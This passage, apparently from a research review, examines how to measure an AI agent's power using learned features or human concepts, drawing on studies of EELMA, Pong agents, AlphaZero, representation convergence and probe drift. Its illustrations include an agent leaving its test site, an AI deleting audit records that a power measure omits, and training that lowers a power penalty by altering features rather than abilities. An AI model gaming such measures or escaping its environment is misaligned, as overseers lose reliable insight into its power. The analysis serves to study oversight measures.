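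Here $s_t$ is a state the agent visits, $a_t$ is its next action, and $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later. The score reflects the agent's actual behaviour, not the most it could achieve, as does the estimate that Myers and colleagues use for their assistant. For example, when Song and colleagues stopped asking an agent to reason step by step before acting, its score in a small grid world fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the same moves were still available.

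EELMA works from transcripts. A pretrained text encoder turns each observation and action into numbers, which a small network compresses to a list of 32. Two more networks learn to pick the text that actually came later from a batch of candidates, with and without the agent's action as input. As in Myers and colleagues' method, the difference between the two matching scores indicates how much the action mattered. EELMA averages this difference over the transcripts. Because the number of candidates is limited, the subtraction leaves some error, so an estimate can be negative even though true mutual information never is.

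The encoder's features reflect whatever helps tell later texts apart, and the measured score depends on how the encoder was trained. In one test, the typical error was 0.107 bits with a frozen encoder and 0.056 bits after light training. Of three lightly trained encoders, the smallest was the most accurate.

### The same state in different words

Song and colleagues tested whether the features depend on wording. They used two text games in which they could calculate the true value from the underlying states. In Gridworld, an agent moves among boxes on a small grid. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods. A small language model reworded the observations. The table gives the root-mean-square error across states, in bits.

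| Method | Observations | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting strings | Reworded | 0.302 | 0.438 |
| EELMA | Fixed format | 0.056 | 0.158 |
| EELMA | Reworded | 0.048 | 0.127 |

Counting fails because it treats each new sentence as a new state. EELMA did slightly better with reworded text than with the fixed format.

The Tower of Hanoi result is less secure than it appears in the table. In an appendix to the same paper, EELMA's average estimate fell from 0.223 bits to 0.025 when the text was reworded, while the true average was 0.295. The estimate for the reworded text was therefore 0.27 bits too low, more than twice the error in the table. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the gap between the averages if both calculations weight the same states in the same way, so the two results must differ in their data or their weighting. In Gridworld, rewording hardly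 changed the average estimate.

The rewording may explain part of the contrast, because an encoder can't recover a state that the text no longer describes clearly. In Gridworld, the language model followed instructions to keep coordinates such as (2, 3) unchanged in every version. In the Tower of Hanoi, one rewording turned disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 into "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

Even the Gridworld result shows only that learned features can leave out a difference people don't care about. It doesn't show that they keep the differences people do care about, because every fact about the state in these games affects where the agent or the disks can go next, whereas a missing backup may affect nothing in the transcript for months.

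### A login that nobody had labelled

Song and colleagues came closer to testing this on a simulated website for managing a shop. The agent normally starts logged in, but in their version it had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o-mini never succeeded.

When scores were averaged within each run, typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.094 bits. Nobody had programmed EELMA to treat logging in as important, and the agent received no reward for it. This is good evidence that a separate encoder's features can reveal a gain in power that people would want to know about.

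A login is an easy case, however, because it changes almost every page the agent sees afterwards, whereas deleting the backups might change one line on a page the agent never opens again.

EELMA also did not single out the step that gives access. When Song and colleagues averaged over individual actions instead of runs, valid usernames scored 0.448 bits and valid passwords 0.210, although a username alone does not give access. One likely reason is that the score reflects what usually follows an action, and an agent that types the right username usually goes on to type the right password. There were also only 22 cases of invalid usernames, and the difference between valid and invalid usernames was not statistically significant.

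### High scores without success

Song and colleagues tested EELMA in a more realistic setting by comparing its scores with the rewards that four language models earned on assigned tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The rank correlation between score and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 in three of the four domains, where 1 means identical rankings. It was only 0.39 across all 16 combinations of model and domain, though simpler measures, such as the variety of pages an agent visited, did worse.

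Reward is an imperfect standard here, because an agent can have a lot of control that its task doesn't require. A high score with a low reward may reflect trivial differences picked up by the features, or real control that the task didn't need. The paper contains examples of both.

Qwen2.5-32B did badly on tasks involving a copy of the discussion site Reddit, but its score was about as high as those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of 106 runs, it left the test site for outside addresses, most often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues write that this artificially inflated the score, but they later describe it as genuine control that was irrelevant to the task. The later description fits better, because a real website is a different outcome from a test page, and an evaluator concerned about power would want to know that an agent had left its test environment. The learned features therefore worked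 as they should, except on the roughly one in five outside visits that led only to a blank page.

EELMA's learned features failed in the retail domain of τ-bench, a test in which agents serve customers by calling software tools. Song and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the test. In the airline domain, larger models had higher EELMA scores and earned more reward. In the retail domain, where the models completed only 3 to 7% of tasks, smaller models had higher scores. The smaller models made up many invalid tool calls, which produced a variety of error messages, and EELMA counted this variety as control.

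The agent's choice of call did determine the message, so the information was real. But an agent that chooses with equal probability among eight invalid calls, each with its own error message, would score 3 bits without changing any order, while one that chooses with equal probability between granting and refusing a refund would score 1 bit. People would describe all eight errors as "nothing happened". Arguably, the paper's own definition would also group them together, because it concerns the underlying state of the environment rather than the text. The encoder had learned to merge different wordings of one state, but it did not merge different error messages when none of the calls had any effect.

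In WebArena's Shopping domain, scores had no clear relationship with reward. GPT-4o scored 0.688 bits and GPT-4o-mini 0.496, yet GPT-4o-mini earned slightly more reward. Song and colleagues suspect that the agents had trouble reasoning about numbers, for instance when they had to find the price range of a printer. If so, neither the features nor the measure failed, because an agent may be able to open any page in a shop and still misread the prices.

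But the Shopping tasks also show that EELMA leaves out some outcomes. An agent submits its answer with a command that ends the run, so the answer cannot affect any later page. The answer could still have large effects if a manager acted on it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture influence over what others believe and decide.

### What agents in Pong respond to

EELMA's encoder reads only transcripts, so its results don't show which distinctions the agents themselves rely on. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) does show this for much simpler agents that play Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. These agents are built so that people can read their decisions. Each one receives a list of named objects and their positions, calculates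 relations such as distances, and chooses its move with a decision tree.

The tree for Pong showed that the agent compared its own paddle's height with its opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball. Over 100,000 frames of play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Agents that had beaten the game now did no better than random play. The same happened to ordinary neural networks trained on screen images. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced these networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the cause hard to see. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, the readable agents learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible.

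Suppose an evaluator had used the networks' own features to measure the agent's control over the ball. In the ordinary game, a feature that tracks the opponent's paddle would have looked like one that tracks the ball, and the score would have been about right. When the opponent is hidden, the agent has hardly any control left, and the same feature no longer gives any information about the ball. A power measure has to cover many situations like this, which never came up in training.

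The experiment shows what the agents' actions depended on, but not whether the networks had a feature for the ball. A probe might well have found one. Using human concepts didn't prevent the problem either, since the readable agents had "ball" on their list from the start and their training still favoured "opponent".

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar shortcuts in other Atari games. They made small changes that should make a game no harder, such as stopping all the traffic on a road that a chicken has to cross. About 130 people each practised one game and then played a changed version. Their scores rose in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard learning methods, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

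Some of the changes affected only colours, which make little difference to people but a large one to a network that learned from pixels. Agents that received lists of objects coped with new colours but still did much worse in most games when the gameplay changed. However, a lower score could result from either poor features or a rigid strategy built on good ones. The networks were also fairly small, and each was trained on a single game, so the results may not apply to language models with much broader training.

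### Concepts from chess programs

The evidence from chess is more favourable to learned features. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. An agent can therefore learn concepts that people use by doing the same task, without any human data.

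Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the network for concepts that people did not yet have. They proceeded as follows:

1. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and compared how many independent directions each set of activations covered. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games covered more, so they searched there.
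2. In a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred sequence of moves and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction $v$ along which the preferred sequence always scores at least as high:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t.$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the inferior sequence. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, keeps most entries at zero. For concepts that a good plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.
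3. They kept a direction only if another AI system played better after studying positions that illustrate it and the direction contained information missing from the human games.
4. Four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to find the best moves in such positions before and after studying AlphaZero's choices.

After being taught, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often. In one position, most players would attack a weakened king at once with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, which takes longer but is the only way to keep the advantage. Schut and colleagues found such concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them.

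This supports the claim that learned features cover distinctions that no designer would list. It also suggests that power measures could use learned features to add to a list of human concepts. But Schut and colleagues discarded every direction that failed the teaching test, so the study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's features people could learn. It involved only four people, and success meant choosing the same moves as the program, which they might do without grasping the concept behind them. Chess also gives people and the program the same goal, whereas on a server a feature can be very useful to an agent and of no interest to anyone else.

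Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a language-model-style network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, and trained probes to detect six human concepts in it, such as control of the centre. In the early layers, their best probes were right about 80 to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to 50 to 65%, where 50% is chance. Accuracy was also lower in Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, falling from 84% to 72% for knights on strong outposts, for example.

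The evidence does not fully support Lomasov and colleagues' conclusion that the network's thinking becomes more alien as it approaches a decision. Early layers are close to the raw board, so a probe there may be computing the concept itself from the position of the pieces. The most flexible probe could use the whole layer but was the least accurate, which suggests that there were too few labelled examples to train it. Still, the result suggests that it would be difficult to base a power measure on the features that steer an agent, because these are likely to lie in the later layers, where human concepts may be hardest to recognise.

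### Do networks converge on the same features?

If capable networks and people all represented the world in much the same way, it would matter less whose features a measure used. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because, on this view, images and texts are like projections of one underlying reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the reasoning to people. If brains share the representation that networks converge on, the factors that make networks more alike, such as scale, should also bring them closer to human brain activity.

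Researchers test for convergence by giving two networks the same items and comparing the results. One common measure, neighbour overlap, finds the $k$ items that each network places closest to a given item and calculates what share of them the two lists have in common. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between items at once:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

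$X$ and $Y$ are tables with one row per item and one column per feature, shifted so that each column averages zero. $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two networks arrange the items identically, apart from rotation and overall scale.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that using wider networks and searching more layers for the best match can inflate such scores. They corrected for this by measuring how high the scores climb when the items are randomly mismatched. Most of the evidence for global convergence then disappeared, but neighbour overlap still increased with scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the result as increasing agreement between networks on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

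The question is still open. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that the correction can itself remove the signs of global convergence, because it applies to the best match over many layers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar features may reflect accidental correlations and that similarity alone doesn't settle what a feature represents.

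Suppose the hypothesis is right and the scores are close to 1. An evaluator still couldn't conclude that a particular distinction is present. Imagine a server with 100 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, one of which is whether the backups exist. Network A has one feature for each fact. Network B has the same features except the one for the backups. Their similarity is

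$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{99}} \approx 0.995.$$

An agent that can only keep or delete the backups has 1 bit of empowerment according to A's features and 0 according to B's.

Neighbour overlap can miss the same gap. Suppose the backups are gone in 10 of 1,000 situations, and network A puts those 10 in their own group while network B scatters them among the rest. If each network lists the five nearest neighbours of every situation, the two networks' lists have almost nothing in common for those 10 but agree on about 99% of their entries for the other 990. The average overlap is about 98%. If the researchers' sample contained no situations with missing backups, the overlap would be 100%.

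A good average can hide failures on rare outcomes, as with Wentworth and Lorell's bound. A power measure also depends on how actions change the world, but most of the research has compared how networks represent fixed images and texts. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension to actions and their effects as largely unexplored.

Networks can also converge on a feature that people would reject. In the Pong study, Delfosse and colleagues tested networks trained with two algorithms, PPO and DQN. Both played well while the opponent was visible and failed when it disappeared, so agreement between them would have been evidence of a shared shortcut.

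## Does either choice survive further learning and optimisation?

Features that now track what people care about may stop doing so after more training. This matters because evaluators compare power scores over time, and developers may train an AI system to raise or lower a score.

### Frozen and retrained encoders

An evaluator who uses a separate encoder can freeze it or keep training it on new data. A frozen encoder describes the same outcome the same way every time, so scores from different months are comparable. But it may not be able to represent outcomes that became possible after its training ended. A retrained encoder can learn to represent them, but retraining can change the scores even when nothing in the world has changed.

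Suppose the server program can reach the three states *plain*, *packed* and *erased*, and retraining leads the encoder to merge the first two:

$$\text{before: } \log_2 3 \approx 1.58 \text{ bits}$$
$$\text{after: } \log_2 2 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The program's measured empowerment falls by more than a third, although it can do everything it could before.

A change in the encoder can also hide a change in the agent. Suppose the program learns between March and June to encrypt the backups and discard the key. The March encoder gives this outcome the same description as *plain*, because the files are still on the disk. The June encoder gives encryption a separate description but uses a single description for *plain* and *packed*.

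| Encoder | March program | June program |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| June | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |

An evaluator who always uses the latest encoder would report 1.58 bits in both months, and so would one who never updates the encoder. The new ability shows up only if the June encoder scores both versions of the program. Evaluators who retrain an encoder therefore need to keep the old agent, or a record of what it could do, and score it again with the new encoder.

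The agent's own features change whenever the agent learns, so an evaluator can freeze only the probe or autoencoder that reads them. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a frozen autoencoder as a "fixed coordinate system" for measuring changes in a model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains that because a frozen autoencoder can't change, any change in its output must come from the model. But an evaluator can't tell from the output alone what kind of change occurred. A weaker reading for "the backups exist" could mean that the network no longer represents the backups, or that it represents them in a direction the old autoencoder doesn't read.

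### How well old probes and autoencoders work on new models

Probes often still work after a model is trained further. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, and the other was the developer's chat model. The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUC, the probability that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of prompts and −0.015 to +0.053 on another. A probe reads activations along a single direction, so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect it.

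A power measure has to decide which description each outcome gets, and that depends on a threshold, so a good AUC isn't enough. In the base models, Tsatsos's probes at their default threshold wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In the models that had learned from written reasoning, the same probes flagged 38 to 68%. The probes still ranked prompts about as well as before, but they classified many of them differently. If a probe for the backups shifted this way, it could give the same description to outcomes it used to separate.

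Some probes also last through much longer training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict how well a language model will do on benchmarks. One probe, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final version of the model. Another type, which works by adjusting the model's weight matrices, became obsolete as those weights changed.

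The features that matter most for an agent's choices may be the least stable. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared probes for a text's authorship before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes on the words of the text changed little. Probes at the last position, where the model forms its answer, carried over only partly, and hardly at all for one model and type of text.

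How well an autoencoder survives further training can also depend on the layer. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two language models for five generations on text written by the previous generation. They compared each generation with a control model given the same amount of training on real text. An autoencoder from before this training reconstructed the models' activations less accurately than the control's, and the gap grew steadily over the generations. In Gemma-2-2B, the larger model, the gap was small in an early layer and large in a late one.

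They explain the loss with a simplified, linear autoencoder. Let $\Sigma_t$ describe how activations vary in generation $t$, $P_0$ the directions the old autoencoder keeps, and $P_t$ the best directions to keep now. The cost of using the old autoencoder is

$$S(t) = \mathrm{tr}\big[(P_t - P_0)\,\Sigma_t\big] \ge 0.$$

For example, suppose activations have two directions and the autoencoder can keep only one. At first the variance is 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second, so it keeps the first and its error is 1. If further training of the agent swaps the variances, the frozen autoencoder's error rises to 4, which is 3 more than the error of an updated one.

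An old autoencoder can fail completely. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to classify images. They then applied an autoencoder from the original network to several versions of the new one:

| Version of the network | Similarity to the original (CKA) | Variation the autoencoder leaves unexplained | Overlap with the original features |
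|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary further training | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Weights averaged with the original | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Further training with a penalty on any change | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

Unexplained variation above 1 means the autoencoder did worse than a reconstruction of all zeros. The last row shows that CKA can fail to reflect changes in the features, since it stayed the same even though feature overlap fell by a third.

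### What retraining repairs

Retraining the autoencoder on each generation removed most of the reconstruction loss that Gupte and colleagues had found. But in Pythia-160M, the smaller model, probes limited to the one, two or five most useful features still did worse than in the control. Probes that used all the features did about as well as in the control, so the information was still there but less concentrated in individual features. It is unclear how general this effect is, because Gemma showed no lasting loss and each model went through the five generations only once.

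As with autoencoders of different sizes, this might hardly affect empowerment over all the features together, but it could change a measure that treats each feature as a goal. An evaluator who labelled one feature "the backups exist" would also have to recheck the label after every retraining.

Retraining a probe can change the score by making the probe more accurate. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probes for information given in the prompt were 78.7% accurate on a base model and 95.3% accurate after its first stage of post-training. Suppose a probe for the backups improved by the same amount and its errors were random. The measured empowerment of a program that can keep or delete the backups would rise from 0.25 to 0.73 bits, even though its true empowerment stayed at 1 bit.

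The opposite happened to another model in the same study, over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. Its own recall of the information fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of retrained probes showed no trend. A score based on those probes could miss a decline in what the agent can do with the information.

Morelli and colleagues propose constraining the network instead of updating the autoencoder. They penalise changes that the old features can't express, as well as activity in features that were inactive for the same image in the original network. The network then learns mainly by making existing features stronger or weaker. The method matched or beat the best existing methods on standard image tests. Applied to a power measure, it would keep old descriptions usable. But it would discourage the agent from forming a feature for a new kind of outcome, which might be the first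 sign that it had gained a new kind of control.

### When human concepts splinter

Retraining a network doesn't change a list of human concepts, but those concepts can become unclear in new situations or when someone adopts a more detailed model of the world. Stuart Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when a concept that works in one model breaks down in the next.

"The backups exist" normally means both that the files are on a disk and that the company can recover them. If a new tool can rebuild deleted files from a short summary, the files can be gone from the disk but still recoverable. Suppose the program has deleted the files and can still keep or erase the summary. The program has 0 bits of empowerment over whether the backups exist if "exist" refers to files on a disk, and 1 bit if it refers to recovery. Both definitions fit every earlier case, so old data can't determine which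 one people meant.

Armstrong suggests that an AI system should watch for cases where natural extensions of a concept disagree, and then ask people or act more cautiously. An evaluator could likewise calculate the score under each extension and treat a large difference as a sign that people need to decide how to extend the concept. De Blanc's map between an old and a new model would give one answer automatically, but it would match each new state to the old state that behaves most like it, regardless of whether that match best serves people's purposes.

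Landownership is a real-world example of a concept splintering. In the discussion of TurnTrout's essay, Kaj Sotala described the old concept as two-dimensional, because no one had to decide how far up a landowner's rights reached until there were aircraft. In the 1946 ruling that upheld public airways, Justice Douglas reasoned that without them every transcontinental flight would expose the operator to countless lawsuits.

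Kaj Sotala (2015), in *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts*, suggests two further reasons for the decision. A plane that flies high enough does the landowner no harm, and before radar a ban would have been very hard to enforce.

The decision also changes a power score. Suppose a landowner can choose whether to admit people on the ground and, separately, whether to admit aircraft. Under the old concept, the landowner has 2 bits of power, and opening the air to everyone removes 1. Under the new concept, owning land never included control of the air, so the landowner had 1 bit all along and loses nothing. An AI system that protected landowners' power as the old concept defined it would have opposed air travel.

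Updating a human concept can therefore change scores, just as retraining an encoder does. But Congress and the Court made their choice in public and gave reasons that people could dispute, whereas nobody decides which outcomes a retrained encoder will merge.

Turner liked Sotala's account but found one step confusing. People are supposed to rebuild their concepts by asking which ones would best fulfil their values, but during such a crisis the values also seem undefined. Sotala answered that the deepest values are probably feelings, such as being loved or safe, which most changes of ontology leave intact. He added that people also come to value for their own sake things they once valued only as means, so they can't derive everything again from basic needs. His answer also creates a problem for a machine that tries to protect what people value, because appearances alone can make people feel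 loved or safe.

### Optimising a score

Optimisation makes errors in a feature map more harmful, because the more plans an AI system searches, the more error inflates the highest score. Suppose the system can choose among 1,000 plans, each of which would actually give a person 1 bit of power, and the measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The plan with the highest score will then appear to give about 2.6 bits on average. With ten plans, the figure would be about 1.8 bits.

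Omissions from a measure of power are worse than random errors, because they favour the same kinds of plan every time. Suppose engineers can choose separately whether to keep or delete the backups and the audit records, which gives them 2 bits of power. An AI system that needs to free disk space gets 10 points for deleting the audit records or 8 for compressing them, and loses 5 points for every bit of power it takes from the engineers. If the measure covers the audit records, deleting them earns only 5 points, so the system compresses them. If the measure covers only the backups, deleting the audit records earns the full 10 points, so the system deletes them.

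The result is the same whether a designer left the audit records off a list or an encoder merged "records kept" with "records deleted". But engineers can notice the designer's omission by reading the list, while finding the encoder's would require someone to think of comparing those two outcomes.

Training an encoder to predict better may not close the gap. Kim (2026) points out in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a description can be good enough for predicting observations and still merge situations in which different actions are best. If nothing the agent observes depends on the audit records, an encoder can predict perfectly without representing them. Kim recommends choosing and testing a description for its purpose, which for a power measure would require knowing which outcomes matter.

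Asking people for feedback has a similar limit. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The person would care a great deal about this, but probably won't notice it unless the system already treats it as important enough to show. People can therefore correct a feature map only for differences they notice.

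If developers penalise an agent for power measured in its own features, training can lower the penalty by changing the features instead of the agent's abilities. For example, the penalty falls if the network stops distinguishing intact backups from deleted ones. The agent could still delete the backups by accident, but the score would no longer reflect the loss.

### Believed and actual power

Even a complete list of human concepts doesn't determine whether a machine should preserve what people believe they can attain or what they can actually attain. Wentworth's example of people who want ghosts to be happy raises this problem. If $X$ is a variable in someone's model of the world and $u(X)$ is how much the person values it, a machine could protect the attainable level of $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, the person's own estimate, or the attainable level of $u(X)$ itself.

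For backups, it is better to maximise the real chance of restoring the files than an engineer's estimate of that chance. Suppose the engineer thinks the chance is 90%, but the disk is corrupt and the real chance is zero. A machine that maximised the estimate could display a message that all is well, while one that maximised the real chance would have to repair the disk or make a new copy.

For ghosts, the second option has no clear meaning. Splintered concepts fall between the two cases. A landowner in 1900 may have believed that they could forbid flights over their land. A machine couldn't have discovered whether they were right by observing the world more closely, because people had not yet decided.

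Turner's example of the driver heading for a cliff shows the danger of using the estimate, since warning the driver would lower the estimate while making survival possible. Turner conceded in the discussion of TurnTrout's essay that the theory's mathematics wasn't good enough to use as an explicit objective.

### Soft maximisation

Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to raise people's power, so they must deal with optimisation pressure directly. Their warning about "wishful thinking" applies especially to the system's model of how people behave. For example, if the model assumes that people read every warning, the system will count them as able to avoid dangers they will overlook. The system's predictions can also influence the behaviour they describe, which makes such errors harder to detect.

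Their main safeguard is to avoid full maximisation. If $Q(a)$ is the score for people's long-term power after action $a$, in bits, the system chooses each action with a probability

$$\pi(a) \propto 2^{\beta Q(a)}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the system favours high scores. Suppose one action gives people 2 bits, and the system scores it correctly. Another gives them 0 bits, but the system scores it at 3 because the model omits a locked door. A system that fully maximises the score always picks the bad action. With $\beta = 1$, the system picks it two thirds of the time, so people get 0.67 bits on average. With $\beta = 5$, it picks the bad action 97% of the time.

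Softness leads to worse choices when the scores are right. If one action gives people 3 bits and 1,000 others give them nothing, a system with $\beta = 1$ chooses the useful action less than 1% of the time. With $\beta = 5$, it does so 97% of the time. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a low $\beta$ leads to more actions that the measure correctly identifies as harmful, while a high $\beta$ leads to more that only look good because of errors in the model or gaps in the measure. They also mention using the measure as a constraint, such as requiring that people's power never fall below its starting level, but this may be impossible to satisfy.

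The formula also depends on how someone lists the actions. If two actions have the same score, the system chooses each half of the time. If the list contains the first action twice, in different words, the system chooses that action two thirds of the time. Soft maximisation therefore needs a rule for when two actions count as different, as well as a rule for when two outcomes do.
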